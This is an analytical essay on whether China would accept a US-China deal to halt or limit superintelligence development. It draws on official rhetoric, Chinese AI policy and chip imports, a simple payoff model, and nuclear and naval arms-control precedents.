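American officials use "dominance" loosely. In December, White House staff titled a press release about a chip factory in Arizona *President Trump Delivers Historic Investment in American Technological Dominance* (2026). The administration's 2025 AI Action Plan opened by announcing "a race to achieve global dominance in AI", which the administration hoped to win largely by getting other countries to adopt American technology. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said that winning meant "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. That outcome would hurt Chinese companies but leave China independent.

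Chinese officials cannot safely rely on this milder reading. If they believe superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage, they have reason to fear that a country seeking only customers could still end up able to give other countries orders.

### The aim of a democratic lead

American company leaders have described in more detail what they would do with a lead. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed an "entente strategy", in which a group of allied democracies would advance quickly in AI while restricting their rivals' access to chips. In Transformer's summary, authoritarian countries would then have to either become liberal democracies and receive a share of AI's economic benefits, or face a superior military equipped with AI. Becoming a liberal democracy would require the Chinese Communist Party to give up its monopoly on power.

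Anthropic stated the aim less starkly in its 2026 paper on the year 2028. It wants democracies to "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months, which it considers necessary to get "favorable terms with authoritarian states". It supports safety talks with Chinese experts, but thinks these talks go best when the United States has a large advantage in capability.

Anthropic's reasons are mainly defensive. It fears that the Party would use advanced AI to automate repression and strengthen its army, and it says it hopes for peaceful relations with China. It also rejects the idea that there is a finish line after which one country has conclusively won. But a Chinese official could read the paper as a plan to negotiate once China is too weak to refuse. Amodei now also wants a US-China speed limit, and the official would have to decide whether that is a different aim or a step towards the same one.

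Others in the industry are blunter. Alex Karp, who runs the military software company Palantir, has said that either America or its adversaries will own AI and that "we have to dominate". In an essay opposing safety regulation, the investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese "global dominance" the greatest risk of AI. The publication Transformer argues that such warnings have been good for business. Palantir won Pentagon contracts worth up to $10 billion while it was calling for more military spending on AI, and technology companies have cited China when lobbying against regulation. Some of these people may sincerely fear China, but their statements are poor evidence of what the American government would do with superintelligence.

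### China's promise never to seek hegemony

Chinese leaders have promised not to seek domination. Xi told the Communist Party's congress in October 2017 that China would never seek hegemony, whatever stage of development it reached. In the same speech he described his central goal, the "great rejuvenation of the Chinese nation", and said China should become a global leader in national strength and influence by mid-century. That year the government published a plan to make China a world leader in AI by 2030.

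These statements do not strictly contradict each other, since a country can lead without commanding others. But if China led the world in both strength and AI, it would have much of what it needed to dominate, whether or not it intended to.

*What Does China Want?*, an article in the China newsletter Pekingnology, argues that Western analysts are wrong to treat Chinese leaders' threatening statements as honest and their peaceful ones as lies. The government repeats the peaceful message in schools, on the evening news and in Party training. The article says that even if the message began as propaganda, it now constrains China's leaders, because 1.4 billion people would notice them openly contradicting it. The article also acknowledges that Beijing is willing to use coercion over a narrow set of "core interests", and force over Taiwan.

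A reader objected in the comments that countries seeking hegemony seldom say so. Imperial Japan claimed to be building a "co-prosperity sphere" that would free Asia from Western empires. The reader suspected that China's official statements would be much the same whether or not it secretly sought hegemony. If so, the promise is very weak evidence of China's intentions.

The domestic constraint also seems weakest for superintelligence. It might deter Xi from announcing a campaign of conquest, but a government with a decisive advantage could impose its will through private demands and tell its own people that other countries had chosen to cooperate.

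### The scholarly dispute

Scholars who study Chinese texts disagree about China's long-term aims. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, argued in *The Long Game* (2021) that China has been trying for decades to "displace the United States as world leader". Doshi compared Party documents and leaders' memoirs with China's military, economic and diplomatic behaviour. According to the book, China first tried to blunt American power, then to build its own power in Asia, and has since extended its strategy worldwide.

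*What Does China Want?* (Kang, Wong and Chan, 2025) comes to nearly the opposite conclusion. It describes China as a "status quo power" that cares most about the stability of its own regime and whose aims abroad are limited to its borders, sovereignty and trade. The paper is based on a computer-assisted analysis of 12,000 articles from *People's Daily* and *Qiushi*, hundreds of speeches by Xi, and speeches by other senior officials. The analysis examined three expressions: "struggle", "rise of the East, decline of the West" and "no intention to replace the United States".

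They also argue that these aims have stayed the same as China has become more powerful. Almost every major issue Beijing cares about, including Taiwan and Tibet, goes back at least to the nineteenth century, and China did not add to the list as its economy grew from $1.2 trillion in 2000 to $17 trillion in 2023. This is their most relevant finding for superintelligence, because it contradicts the common view that a state's aims expand as its power grows.

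The journal *International Security* printed the replies in summer 2026 as Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues' *Correspondence* (2026). Andrea Ghiselli and Todd Hall objected that counting words can miss important evidence, because Beijing usually attacks the United States through euphemisms. For example, a search for "the United States" would miss Xi's complaint in Shanghai about "overstretching the national security concept". The replies also dispute the claim of continuity, arguing that even if China's goals have not changed, its clashes with neighbours show that it has taken more risks as its capabilities have grown.

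Jamie Gruffydd-Jones (2026) argued in *Correspondence* that the texts could not answer the question because they reveal only "what China says it wants". Kang and colleagues had admitted that nobody could know whether the stated goals were empty rhetoric, but said the words at least showed what China wants its own people to believe. Gruffydd-Jones replied that this may still differ from what China's leaders believe.

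The objection about sincerity applies less to Doshi, who looked at what China did as well as what its leaders said. But China's actions are ambiguous too, since a navy that can keep American ships away from Taiwan could serve a limited aim or be a first step toward a much larger one.

Neither account can show what China would want if it could dominate the world, because both describe a China that could not. In an interview quoted by the Sinica Podcast, Da Wei, a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, said that China was not "so eager" to replace the United States as the world's leading country and also lacked the capability. Superintelligence might give China that capability, and nobody knows whether China would then become more eager. Having an economy 14 times as large was a serious test of whether China's ambitions grow with its power, but China still faced a stronger rival that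 could resist it.

China might also use a decisive advantage aggressively even if its ambitions didn't grow. It already claims Taiwan, and it would no longer need to fear an American response if it used force there. It would also have a strong defensive reason to stop every other country from building superintelligence, and those countries would probably call that domination. The same reasoning applies to an American government that sincerely wanted only to protect democracy.

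A promise by today's leaders would not settle the matter either, since the commitment problem still applies and they might change their minds or lose office.

### What such talk does to the chances of a deal

In the payoff model of China's choice, ambition raises W, the value of winning the race, and fear of American rule lowers L, the value of coming second. In the table below, China has a 20% chance of winning (p = 0.2), racing has a 10% chance of catastrophe (r = 0.1), and *b* is the chance that a deal breaks and leaves China second. The numbers are again illustrative.

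| China's aims and fears | Racing | Parity deal | Frozen lead | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case (W = 100, L = 10, b = 0.2) | 25.2 | 34 | 22 | Accept parity, refuse a frozen lead |
| Limited aims (W = 60, L = 10, b = 0.2) | 18 | 34 | 22 | Accept either |
| Wants to dominate (W = 200, L = 10, b = 0.2) | 43.2 | 34 | 22 | Refuse both |
| Second place means subjugation (W = 100, L = 0, b = 0.2) | 18 | 32 | 20 | Accept either |
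| The same, but expects the deal to break (W = 100, L = 0, b = 0.6) | 18 | 16 | 10 | Refuse both |

The answer therefore depends partly on whether Doshi or Kang and colleagues are right about China's aims. If those aims are as limited as Kang and colleagues believe, winning the race is worth less to China, and it might accept even a frozen lead. If China wants to dominate, it would refuse both deals at these odds.

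But an ambitious China might not refuse a deal. With W at 200, it would still prefer a parity deal to racing if it put its chance of winning below about 15%. It could sign to stop the American programme, catch up under the terms of the deal, and break out when its chances had improved. The danger from an ambitious China is therefore mainly that it might sign and later cheat, whereas a refusal would at least make its intentions obvious.

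If China fears that coming second would mean subjugation, racing becomes so risky for it, as the weaker side, that it accepts either deal. This supports the second inference, that a country afraid of American conquest should want a treaty. The argument holds even if China's leaders aren't peaceful and don't worry about losing control of AI.

However, China would have to make the treaty with the country it fears. If American talk of domination also raises *b* from 0.2 to 0.6, China expects 16 from a parity deal and 18 from racing, so it refuses the deal.

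Threats look even less useful for getting the United States better terms. China would have accepted parity in the original case anyway, so all a threat can add is China's consent to a frozen US lead. With L at 0, China accepts a frozen lead only if it thinks the chance of the deal breaking is below 28%, compared with 55% for parity. For a threat to work, Washington would have to make Beijing very afraid of losing the race while hardly damaging its trust in an American promise.

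Fear is much less likely to persuade the country that is ahead, so warnings about Chinese domination are unlikely to make Washington want a treaty while it expects to win. If Americans also came to see second place as subjugation, as Karp and Andreessen suggest they should, racing with an 80% chance of winning would be worth 72 to the United States instead of 73.8, still far more than a parity deal.

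There is a little direct evidence that American language has damaged trust. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration released its AI Action Plan. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at one meeting said the plan's opening line about global dominance made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is one person's remark, but it is consistent with the suspicion of American motives in Chinese state media.

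On the other hand, Trump told the UN just before Xi's September visit that the United States would keep its lead over China, and the two presidents still agreed to the SI Dialogue. Chinese leaders evidently do not treat every boast as a reason to stop talking. But a dialogue requires very little trust, because neither country gives anything up by attending.

Inspections would restore only part of the trust that a halt or a parity deal needs. They could show Beijing that American companies were not secretly training a forbidden model, but not that the next president would stay in the agreement. Having heard American leaders promise to win, Beijing may worry more about an open withdrawal than about a secret programme.

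Enough fear of AI itself could outweigh this distrust. Greminger, who heads the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, argues that rivals have cooperated before on dangers such as nuclear proliferation and the thinning of the ozone layer, and that a shared sense of threat may be enough to get Washington and Beijing to do the same. The model gives this some support. In it, China prefers parity to racing once it puts the chance of catastrophe in a race above 20%, even if second place means subjugation and the deal has a 60% chance of breaking.

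## What China's own AI programme suggests it wants

China's budgets, chip purchases and regulations are better evidence than its speeches of what it would lose by accepting a deal, because they take more money and effort. China would lose little from a halt if it mainly wants AI in its factories and hospitals, but it would lose what it wants most if it is trying to build superintelligence.

Chinese plans and companies discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI) more often than superintelligence. AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as a person, which would make it less capable than superintelligence. But many American researchers expect AGI to lead quickly to superintelligence, because machines that could do AI research could build better machines.

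### The case that China is not racing

China's main AI policy, "AI Plus", aims to spread the technology through the economy. The 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets the national agenda for 2026 to 2030, treats AI chiefly as a way to raise productivity, whereas the previous plan treated it mainly as frontier research, according to *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) by Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. Concordia AI also reports that China's planning minister cited a forecast of more than 10 trillion yuan in AI-related output by 2030. Particle.news' *China Elevates 'AI Plus' in Five-Year Plan* reports a goal of AI in 90% of the economy by 2030.

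On AGI, the plan promises only to "explore development paths", in the English wording of Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026). Concordia AI points out that the Chinese phrase can also mean AI for general purposes, and that "exploring" doesn't imply a deadline or confidence in any one route. Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, still expects Chinese planners to "bet big" on AI, but on systems such as robots and brain-computer interfaces.

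Some Chinese scholars think the American goal is a fantasy. In *China's AI Strategy*, an essay from September 2025, Di Dongsheng compares it to a Daoist's quest for immortality and says the great breakthrough may never arrive. Di likens Chinese AI to an experienced craftsman who keeps improving at particular jobs. Di teaches at Renmin University in Beijing and often exchanges views with government planners, though that doesn't make the essay official policy.

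Chinese laboratories also seem to define AGI modestly. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) describe conversations at July's World AI Conference in Shanghai, where laboratory staff generally defined AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work" and saw it as one long-term goal among several.

Open-weight releases also look odd for a country in an all-out race, because a government that expected the best AI to decide who ruled the world would be unlikely to let its companies give theirs away. But open releases can also help China compete. Di argues that they thwart American companies' hopes of a monopoly and win over other countries, and compares the approach to Mao's strategy of encircling the cities from the countryside. Open releases also attract customers. Fortune (2026) reported that in mid-July Chinese companies briefly held all five top places on OpenRouter,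 a marketplace where developers choose between models.

Beijing may be reconsidering how open Chinese AI should be. Graylin and colleagues cite press reports from July that officials were considering limits on foreign access to China's most capable models, including unreleased ones. But laboratory leaders in Shanghai said they had felt no pressure to stop publishing. New export controls on AI followed in October, though Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* judged that they were "not the end of open weight".

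Spending appears to support the same conclusion. American companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars to advance the frontier, while Chinese companies have put "good enough" models into businesses and government services, according to the German broadcaster DW. In January, investors valued the whole of Moonshot, one of China's best laboratories, at $10 billion, according to an April article in Fortune (2026).

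But low spending may reflect a shortage of chips to buy rather than a lack of ambition. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia card that American rules allow, worth over $35 billion at list prices, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report.

The same doubt applies to China's position a few months behind the frontier. Following is cheaper than leading, because the leader pays for the failed experiments, so it would be a sensible strategy for a country that mainly wanted useful products. But Graylin found that Chinese laboratories still wanted more advanced chips, so they may be following only because they can't lead.

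### The case that it is, or soon will be

In *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Qian (2026) calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning interested in AGI but not convinced that it is near and will transform everything. Qian thinks this is changing. The Five-Year Plan lists AGI separately from general-purpose models, which suggests to Qian that the planners no longer use "AGI" to mean just those models. In April 2025 Zheng Nanning, a professor who argues that AI systems should refine their own behaviour through repeated action, briefed Xi and the rest of the Politburo.

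The phrase in the plan is weak evidence either way. Concordia AI considers it ambiguous. Lu Chuanying of Tongji University wrote that China's strategic documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI. The claim appears in Xiao, Sun and colleagues' *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), a Tsinghua University collection that came out in June, three months after the plan.

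The laboratories' work is more informative, and some of it resembles recursive self-improvement. In January Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, predicted that "AI training AI" would become a reality, according to Caixin Global (2026). In February MiniMax, which other Chinese companies regard as purely commercial, said AI was writing 80% of its new code. Qian also describes a system at the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, that feeds records of AI agents' work back into their training. The institute said the system found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. Z.ai wants its next model to train itself.

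None of these claims describes a runaway process. People at MiniMax can still decide what the code should do, and a count of new designs doesn't show that any of them is better than those already in use. *China's AI Labs Turn Self-Improving Models Into A Chip-Efficiency Test*, an article on the minor news site SendTech Times, lists similar claims from ByteDance, Tsinghua and a team linked to Xiaomi. It finds the best evidence in narrow engineering tasks, such as speeding up the small programs that run on chips. A company short of chips would want such speedups whatever it believed about superintelligence.

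Many Chinese researchers expect AI self-improvement to work differently from the American version. Zhang Peng, who runs Z.ai, describes first building a "brain" that understands language and images, then giving it hands and feet. The AI acts in the world, learns from the result and changes its own model. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, thinks enough such cycles could produce an intelligence that surpasses its training. This loop is slower than one in which software rewrites software, because robots take time to act. It suits a country with many factories and few advanced chips, which Qian suspects is partly why the theory became popular.

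Qian warns that China could approach superintelligence without announcing it. MiniMax and the Shanghai institute did not call their work "recursive self-improvement". Qian doesn't think they were hiding anything, since automated coding is useful to any software company. But the lack of American terms is poor evidence that Chinese labs aren't doing the work.

The state is also paying for the hardware that a longer race would need. In the Five-Year Plan, it promises to take unconventional measures to achieve chip breakthroughs and to study whether to build very large computing clusters. Paul Triolo, one of the Shanghai visitors, told Fortune that the delivery company Meituan had trained a model with 1.6 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on Chinese hardware. He said this would have been "inconceivable" in October 2022. At the conference, Huawei showed a system that links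 8,192 of its chips to make up for each chip's weakness. According to Graylin, DeepSeek is now partly state-owned and expects long-term state support.

Chinese chips are not yet good enough for the best models. People who use Huawei's chips told Graylin that the chips were about two generations behind the leading foreign ones. Frontier training still relies largely on chips in the class of Nvidia's newer Blackwell design, which Chinese laboratories access through partners abroad.

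Some Chinese buyers also evade the export controls. The most concrete recent evidence comes from procurement records. According to *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite U.S. blacklist, records show* (2026), a university with close ties to the Chinese military bought the chips in October despite being on an American blacklist. Reuters has weaker but broader evidence from three unnamed people, who told it that small quantities of chips had entered China through intermediaries. One of them said that sellers were asking more than 20 million yuan for a server with Blackwell chips, which the controls forbid. The records are good evidence that some buyers get around the controls, but they don't show a state project to build superintelligence, since the same chips could be used to design weapons, analyse intelligence or run a chatbot.

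The allegation that Chinese laboratories copy American models comes largely from their American competitors, including Anthropic. An American company can see suspicious patterns in the questions customers send to its models, but it can't see what a Chinese laboratory did with the answers. Even if the allegation is true, copying is more consistent with a country that is following than with one about to take the lead, because training on a stronger model's answers helps a laboratory approach that model's level but is much less useful for going beyond it.

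In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, the China expert Sheehan (2026) still describes the two countries as in an "accelerating race" to build the most powerful AI systems first. The military part may be the hardest to give up. Qi Haotian, another contributor to the Tsinghua collection, writes that both countries have put AI at the centre of military modernisation and that neither is likely to make concessions on its own initiative.

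### Why Beijing turned away Nvidia's chips

China has repeatedly declined chips that its own companies wanted. Nvidia designed the first of these, the H20, to comply with American export controls. It had too little raw power to train large models well, but it was well suited to inference (running a model after training). Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025 and relented in July, but China then refused to buy it.

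Later in 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200, which can train large models, to approved Chinese customers. This time Beijing allowed limited imports. In July 2026 officials told companies they could buy H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in all, but should use Chinese chips for inference, according to the Reuters report, which cites The Information. The first deliveries reached ByteDance and Tencent in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that American licences were thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but most of these had to stay outside mainland China.

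By early November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. An H200 performs roughly as many operations a second as an H100. Running at half their peak speed, 600,000 H200s could repeat the calculation that trained DeepSeek-R1 in under four hours, if engineers could link them together. Chinese companies wanted the chips, and by the end of October a server with eight of them cost more than 6 million yuan on the unofficial market, about three times as much as a year before.

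Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed H200-family chips in its latest quarter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). But on 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said it would ship no more and expected no further revenue from them, Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) reported. Nvidia was under pressure in Washington as well as short of permits in Beijing, so its decision to stop selling is weaker evidence of what China wants than the long delay before it.

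One explanation for the delay is that Beijing wants to make its own chips and fears depending on America's. *Back to the Future*, written by the research firm Rhodium Group just after Washington allowed H20 sales to China again, predicted this conflict. The American commerce secretary had said he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology, and Rhodium thought no Chinese government would accept that. Every H200 used for inference also takes a sale from Huawei. The reported division of work fits this explanation well, because Beijing admits foreign chips only where Chinese ones aren't good enough.

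Another possibility is that Beijing is bargaining. Washington sells China better chips as China's own improve, which Rhodium Group calls a "sliding scale", so supporting Huawei also brings better offers from Nvidia. Washington did offer the H200 after China refused the H20, but that offer followed wider trade negotiations, and Beijing then held up most of the H200s too. If it had mainly wanted more Nvidia chips, it would have taken them. Graylin heard different requests in Shanghai. People most often wanted Washington to remove Chinese companies from its blacklists, and they also hoped to use TSMC's factories, which would help China produce chips of its own design.

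A third reading is that the refusals show China sees no urgent race. The host of Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, a podcast interview with the head of Concordia AI, asked why a country pursuing AGI above all else would not buy every chip it could get. But a country may accept slower progress now because it expects the contest to last ten years and wants to be independent by the end of it. The rule that most H200s stay abroad also limits dependence more than training, since a company can use chips in Malaysia or Singapore to train a model for use at home.

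Suppose that China is equally likely to be in a sprint to superintelligence, in a long race, or not in a race at all. Suppose also that the chance of a government blocking most of these chips is 10% if it is sprinting, 70% if it is in a long race, and 60% if it is not racing. By Bayes' rule, the refusals then lower the probability of a sprint from 33% to 7%, and raise the probability of a long race to 50% and of no race to 43%. These inputs are guesses, but most plausible guesses would produce a similar pattern. The refusals are therefore strong evidence that Beijing does not expect superintelligence to decide everything within two or three years, but almost no evidence about whether it wants to win in the end.

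### What China's safety rules restrict

China has what Sheehan calls the world's most extensive and detailed AI regulations. Companies must register their models and have them tested. Rules also cover labels on AI-generated content, companion chatbots and, increasingly, agents that act on a user's behalf. Developers in Shanghai told Graylin that these obligations were already a burden. That burden makes the rules stronger evidence of concern than a speech would be, but it doesn't show what the concern is about.

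China's AI regulation is mostly about what AI tells the public. The main regulation on generative AI, from 2023, requires providers to uphold "core socialist values" and to prevent content that incites subversion, according to the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that a newer rule bans virtual romantic partners for minors and requires parents' consent before children under 14 use companion chatbots. These rules could matter a good deal to Chinese users, but they wouldn't slow a laboratory trying to build superintelligence.

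Measures that mention more extreme dangers tend to have less force. September's AI safety governance framework covers self-improving AI, but it is guidance from a standards committee, TC260, not law. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* reports that a revision of the Cybersecurity Law added a clause on AI but created no new legal requirement. It also reports that guidelines for responding to AI emergencies mention risks from frontier models only briefly. In March, Concordia AI saw no sign that a comprehensive AI law was imminent.

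The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, describes itself as China's counterpart to the government AI safety institutes of Britain and the United States, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports that five months later the association hosted the first main session on AI safety at the World AI Conference, where the head of a state-affiliated think tank warned that people could misuse AI to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The association gives foreign governments somebody to talk to, but it is not a regulator and cannot order a laboratory to stop.

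None of these measures limits the computation used to train a frontier model or how capable the model can be, and none bans research into AI self-improvement. The testing requirement applies to consumer products, so a laboratory could build a much more powerful model for its own use without triggering it. American law doesn't impose such limits either, but the proposals for a halt would require both countries to adopt them.

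Official interest in loss of control seems to be growing from a low base. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk but made it a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon. In July 2026 Graylin found that regulators still cared mainly about politically sensitive content and laboratories hardly considered loss of control. Graylin expected proposals based on that danger to make little progress, and thought joint work against hackers and makers of biological weapons would do better. By September, however, China's AI regulator was publicly flagging loss of control and AI's biological risks, according to Concordia AI.

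The people who write the standards have mixed incentives. Zhou Bowen leads TC260's AI safety group, and its vice-chairs include an official from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. At the group's first meeting, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". He also directs the Shanghai AI Lab and has his own theory of how to reach AGI. He may understand the danger better than an ordinary regulator, but he would also lose more from a ban on the research.

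China's rules make AI companies register their models, test them and filter their answers, so the government could probably make the same companies report large training runs. To keep a deal, China would have less difficulty controlling DeepSeek or Moonshot than deciding that it wanted to, and convincing Washington that no secret state project was exempt.

### What a halt would take away

Much of "AI Plus" could survive a halt like the one MIRI proposes, since factories and hospitals could keep using existing models. If China wanted only productivity, it would lose the gains from stronger future models but would still have years of work to do applying the ones it has.

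A China with these priorities should care more about chips than about building the most advanced models, because spreading AI through an economy takes an enormous number of chips for inference. A deal that froze America's lead in compute would therefore hurt "AI Plus" more than a cap on training would. Beijing might accept the cap if it could keep building data centres, but the chips in them would make a later breakout quicker, as Gan's model showed.

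Robotics is another difficulty. Beijing is determined to lead the industry, but a ban on research towards superintelligence might extend to it if China's researchers are right that AI can improve itself by acting in the physical world. Negotiators would also have to define forbidden work by what a laboratory does, because researchers who have never called their work "recursive self-improvement" could easily evade a ban that used that term.

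In the payoff model, China may refuse a deal even if it would lose little by giving up the race. Suppose it cares mainly about applications, so that winning is worth only 60 and coming second is worth 30. With a 20% chance of winning and no risk of catastrophe, racing is worth 36. A parity deal with a 20% chance of breaking is worth 38, but if foreign inspections reduce that by 5 points, the deal is worth 33 and China refuses. It signs if it puts the chance of catastrophe above about 8%.

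Now suppose Beijing becomes convinced that superintelligence is possible and decisive, so that winning is worth 200 and coming second only 10. With the same odds and inspections, China would sign only if it put the chance of catastrophe above about 40%. The belief that would give China a reason to accept inspectors would also make winning much more attractive.

Evidence that China is not racing to build superintelligence supports both answers. If it is not racing, Beijing would give up less in a halt than American hawks suppose, but it may also not see enough danger to justify an intrusive treaty. It would be easiest to get Beijing to sign after its leaders begin to take loss of control seriously but before they decide that China must have superintelligence first.

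## What weaker powers have done in past arms control

Stronger countries have several times asked a weaker rival to accept limits on weapons, and the responses are a rough guide to how Beijing might respond to a deal on superintelligence. Japan accepted in 1922, and the Soviet Union refused in 1946. China's own record is the most useful evidence because it has refused some offers and accepted others.

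### The Soviet refusal of the Baruch Plan

In June 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. Its delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to a new UN commission that an international authority should own or control all dangerous nuclear work, from uranium mines to reactors. The authority would inspect every country, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would destroy its bombs only after the system was working.

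Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and give up its bomb programme while the Americans still had their weapons. Even if Washington had kept its promise, American scientists would have had knowledge of how to build a bomb that Soviet scientists lacked. Five days after the Americans presented the plan, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries ban and destroy all bombs first and discuss controls afterwards. That would have ended the American monopoly before inspections began. In December the commission approved the American plan with the Soviet Union abstaining, but the plan could go no further because the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council. Stalin had ordered a crash bomb programme in August 1945 and never paused it, and it produced a successful test in August 1949.

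The Soviet rejection of the Baruch Plan is probably the closest precedent for China refusing a deal that would freeze a US lead. MIRI's draft avoids the plan's worst feature, because both countries would stop at the same time, but it would still leave the United States with more chips and better existing models. It is weaker evidence about a parity deal, since nobody offered Stalin one, and he might have refused any terms that brought inspectors into the Soviet Union.

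### Japan's inferior navy

In 1921 Japan had the world's third-largest navy and was spending nearly a third of its government budget on it. Japan was in a shipbuilding race with the United States, whose economy was several times as large. At a conference in Washington, the Americans proposed that the main naval powers scrap many of their battleships and fix the size of their fleets. Japan asked for 70% of American tonnage, which its planners considered the minimum for defense against an American fleet. In the treaty of 6 February 1922 it accepted 60%, or 315,000 tons against 525,000 each for the United States and Britain.

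Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led Japan's delegation, believed that Japan could not win the race. Without a treaty, the Americans could have built ships until Japan had much less than 60% of their strength. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications in the Philippines, Guam or Hong Kong. The treaty therefore left Japan formally weaker but fairly secure in its own waters. American codebreakers had also read Tokyo's instructions and knew that it would settle for 60%. This gave the Americans an advantage in the bargaining and removed the uncertainty that Fearon thinks can prevent a deal.

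Japan's reasons for signing did not last. Many naval officers had always resented the ratio, and they gained influence as nationalists and the military came to dominate Japanese politics. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave the treaty. In January 1936 it walked out of a new conference in London because the United States and Britain would not grant it equality. The limits ended that December, and within a year Japan had begun building the *Yamato*, the heaviest battleship in history.

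Japan's case is the best historical evidence that a country may accept a deal that locks in a rival's lead if its leaders expect to lose the race and the rival gives them something valuable in exchange. It also shows that such a deal can end badly, though the limits on battleships lasted almost 15 years, about as long as the AI Futures Project thinks Plan A would need.

### China's early refusals

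In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. All three had the bomb, while China was about a year away from its first test. The three countries tried to bring China into the treaty to stop it from developing nuclear weapons (Wu 2025, *Why Isn't China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?*). Wu teaches international relations at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

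Beijing called the treaty a "big fraud" meant to protect a nuclear monopoly, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Could China's New Nuclear Weapons Signal a New Era of Arms Control?* China tested its first bomb, above ground, on 16 October 1964. Mao had authorised the programme in 1955, during a confrontation over islands near Taiwan that the United States had pledged to defend with nuclear weapons. China continued the programme even though the Kennedy administration considered military action to stop it, according to Gallagher (2019) in *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability*.

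The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 required much less of China. It let the five countries that had already tested a nuclear bomb keep their weapons and required everyone else to go without. China was one of the five, so joining would have placed almost no limits on its military and would have helped preserve its advantage over India and Japan. China still refused to join, arguing that the treaty discriminated against developing countries. The Beijing government was diplomatically isolated at the time and did not hold China's UN seat until 1971.

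China finally joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992. Washington had made membership a condition for putting a nuclear cooperation agreement into full effect, and China's nuclear industry wanted American technology. Gallagher thinks these benefits alone would not have been enough. By then the United States and the Soviet Union had also agreed to scrap their intermediate-range missiles and cut their long-range ones, and many developing countries had joined the treaty, which made it look more legitimate to Beijing. Beijing might similarly resist an AI agreement that required little of China if it thought the agreement ranked countries unfairly.

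### The unequal test ban that China signed

The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty of 1996 banned all nuclear explosions, including those underground. By Wu's count, China had carried out 45 tests and the United States 1,050, so the ban locked in a large American lead in testing. China's weapons scientists wanted more tests to develop warheads small enough to fit several on one missile, which the other four recognised nuclear powers could already do. China still stopped testing in July 1996 and signed the treaty on 24 September, the day it opened for signature.

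Alastair Iain Johnston, a political scientist who studied Chinese arms control, had expected otherwise. Using evidence up to autumn 1995, he predicted that China would help with the negotiations for the sake of its image but would not commit in 1996 if that prevented it from developing more flexible nuclear forces. According to Gallagher, however, China made several concessions in the final year. It dropped its demand for an exemption for "peaceful" explosions, stopped insisting that all nuclear powers also promise not to use the weapons first, and compromised on the rules for inspections. It also agreed to let countries use evidence from their own satellites and sensors to request an inspection, although the United States had far better ones.

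Gallagher explains the decision largely by Chinese leaders' beliefs that their existing designs were good enough to deter an attack and that Washington and Moscow were giving nuclear weapons a smaller role. Gill and Medeiros (2000) give more weight to foreign pressure in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*. After France's last test in January 1996, China was the only country still testing. Japan had suspended part of its aid in protest, and China's neighbours in Central Asia were complaining about fallout. Gill and Medeiros call the treaty the first in which China agreed, together with other countries, to cap its own weapons under verifiable conditions.

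The test ban is therefore the best precedent for China accepting a treaty that preserves another country's lead. But China already had a working bomb when it signed, and the treaty only made that bomb harder to improve. A halt on superintelligence would stop China before it had any, which makes the halt more like the treaty that Beijing rejected in 1963.

According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation, China has still not ratified the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. It has promised to do so once the United States does, but the US Senate voted against ratification in 1999, and the treaty has never entered into force. Both countries have observed a voluntary moratorium on nuclear tests.

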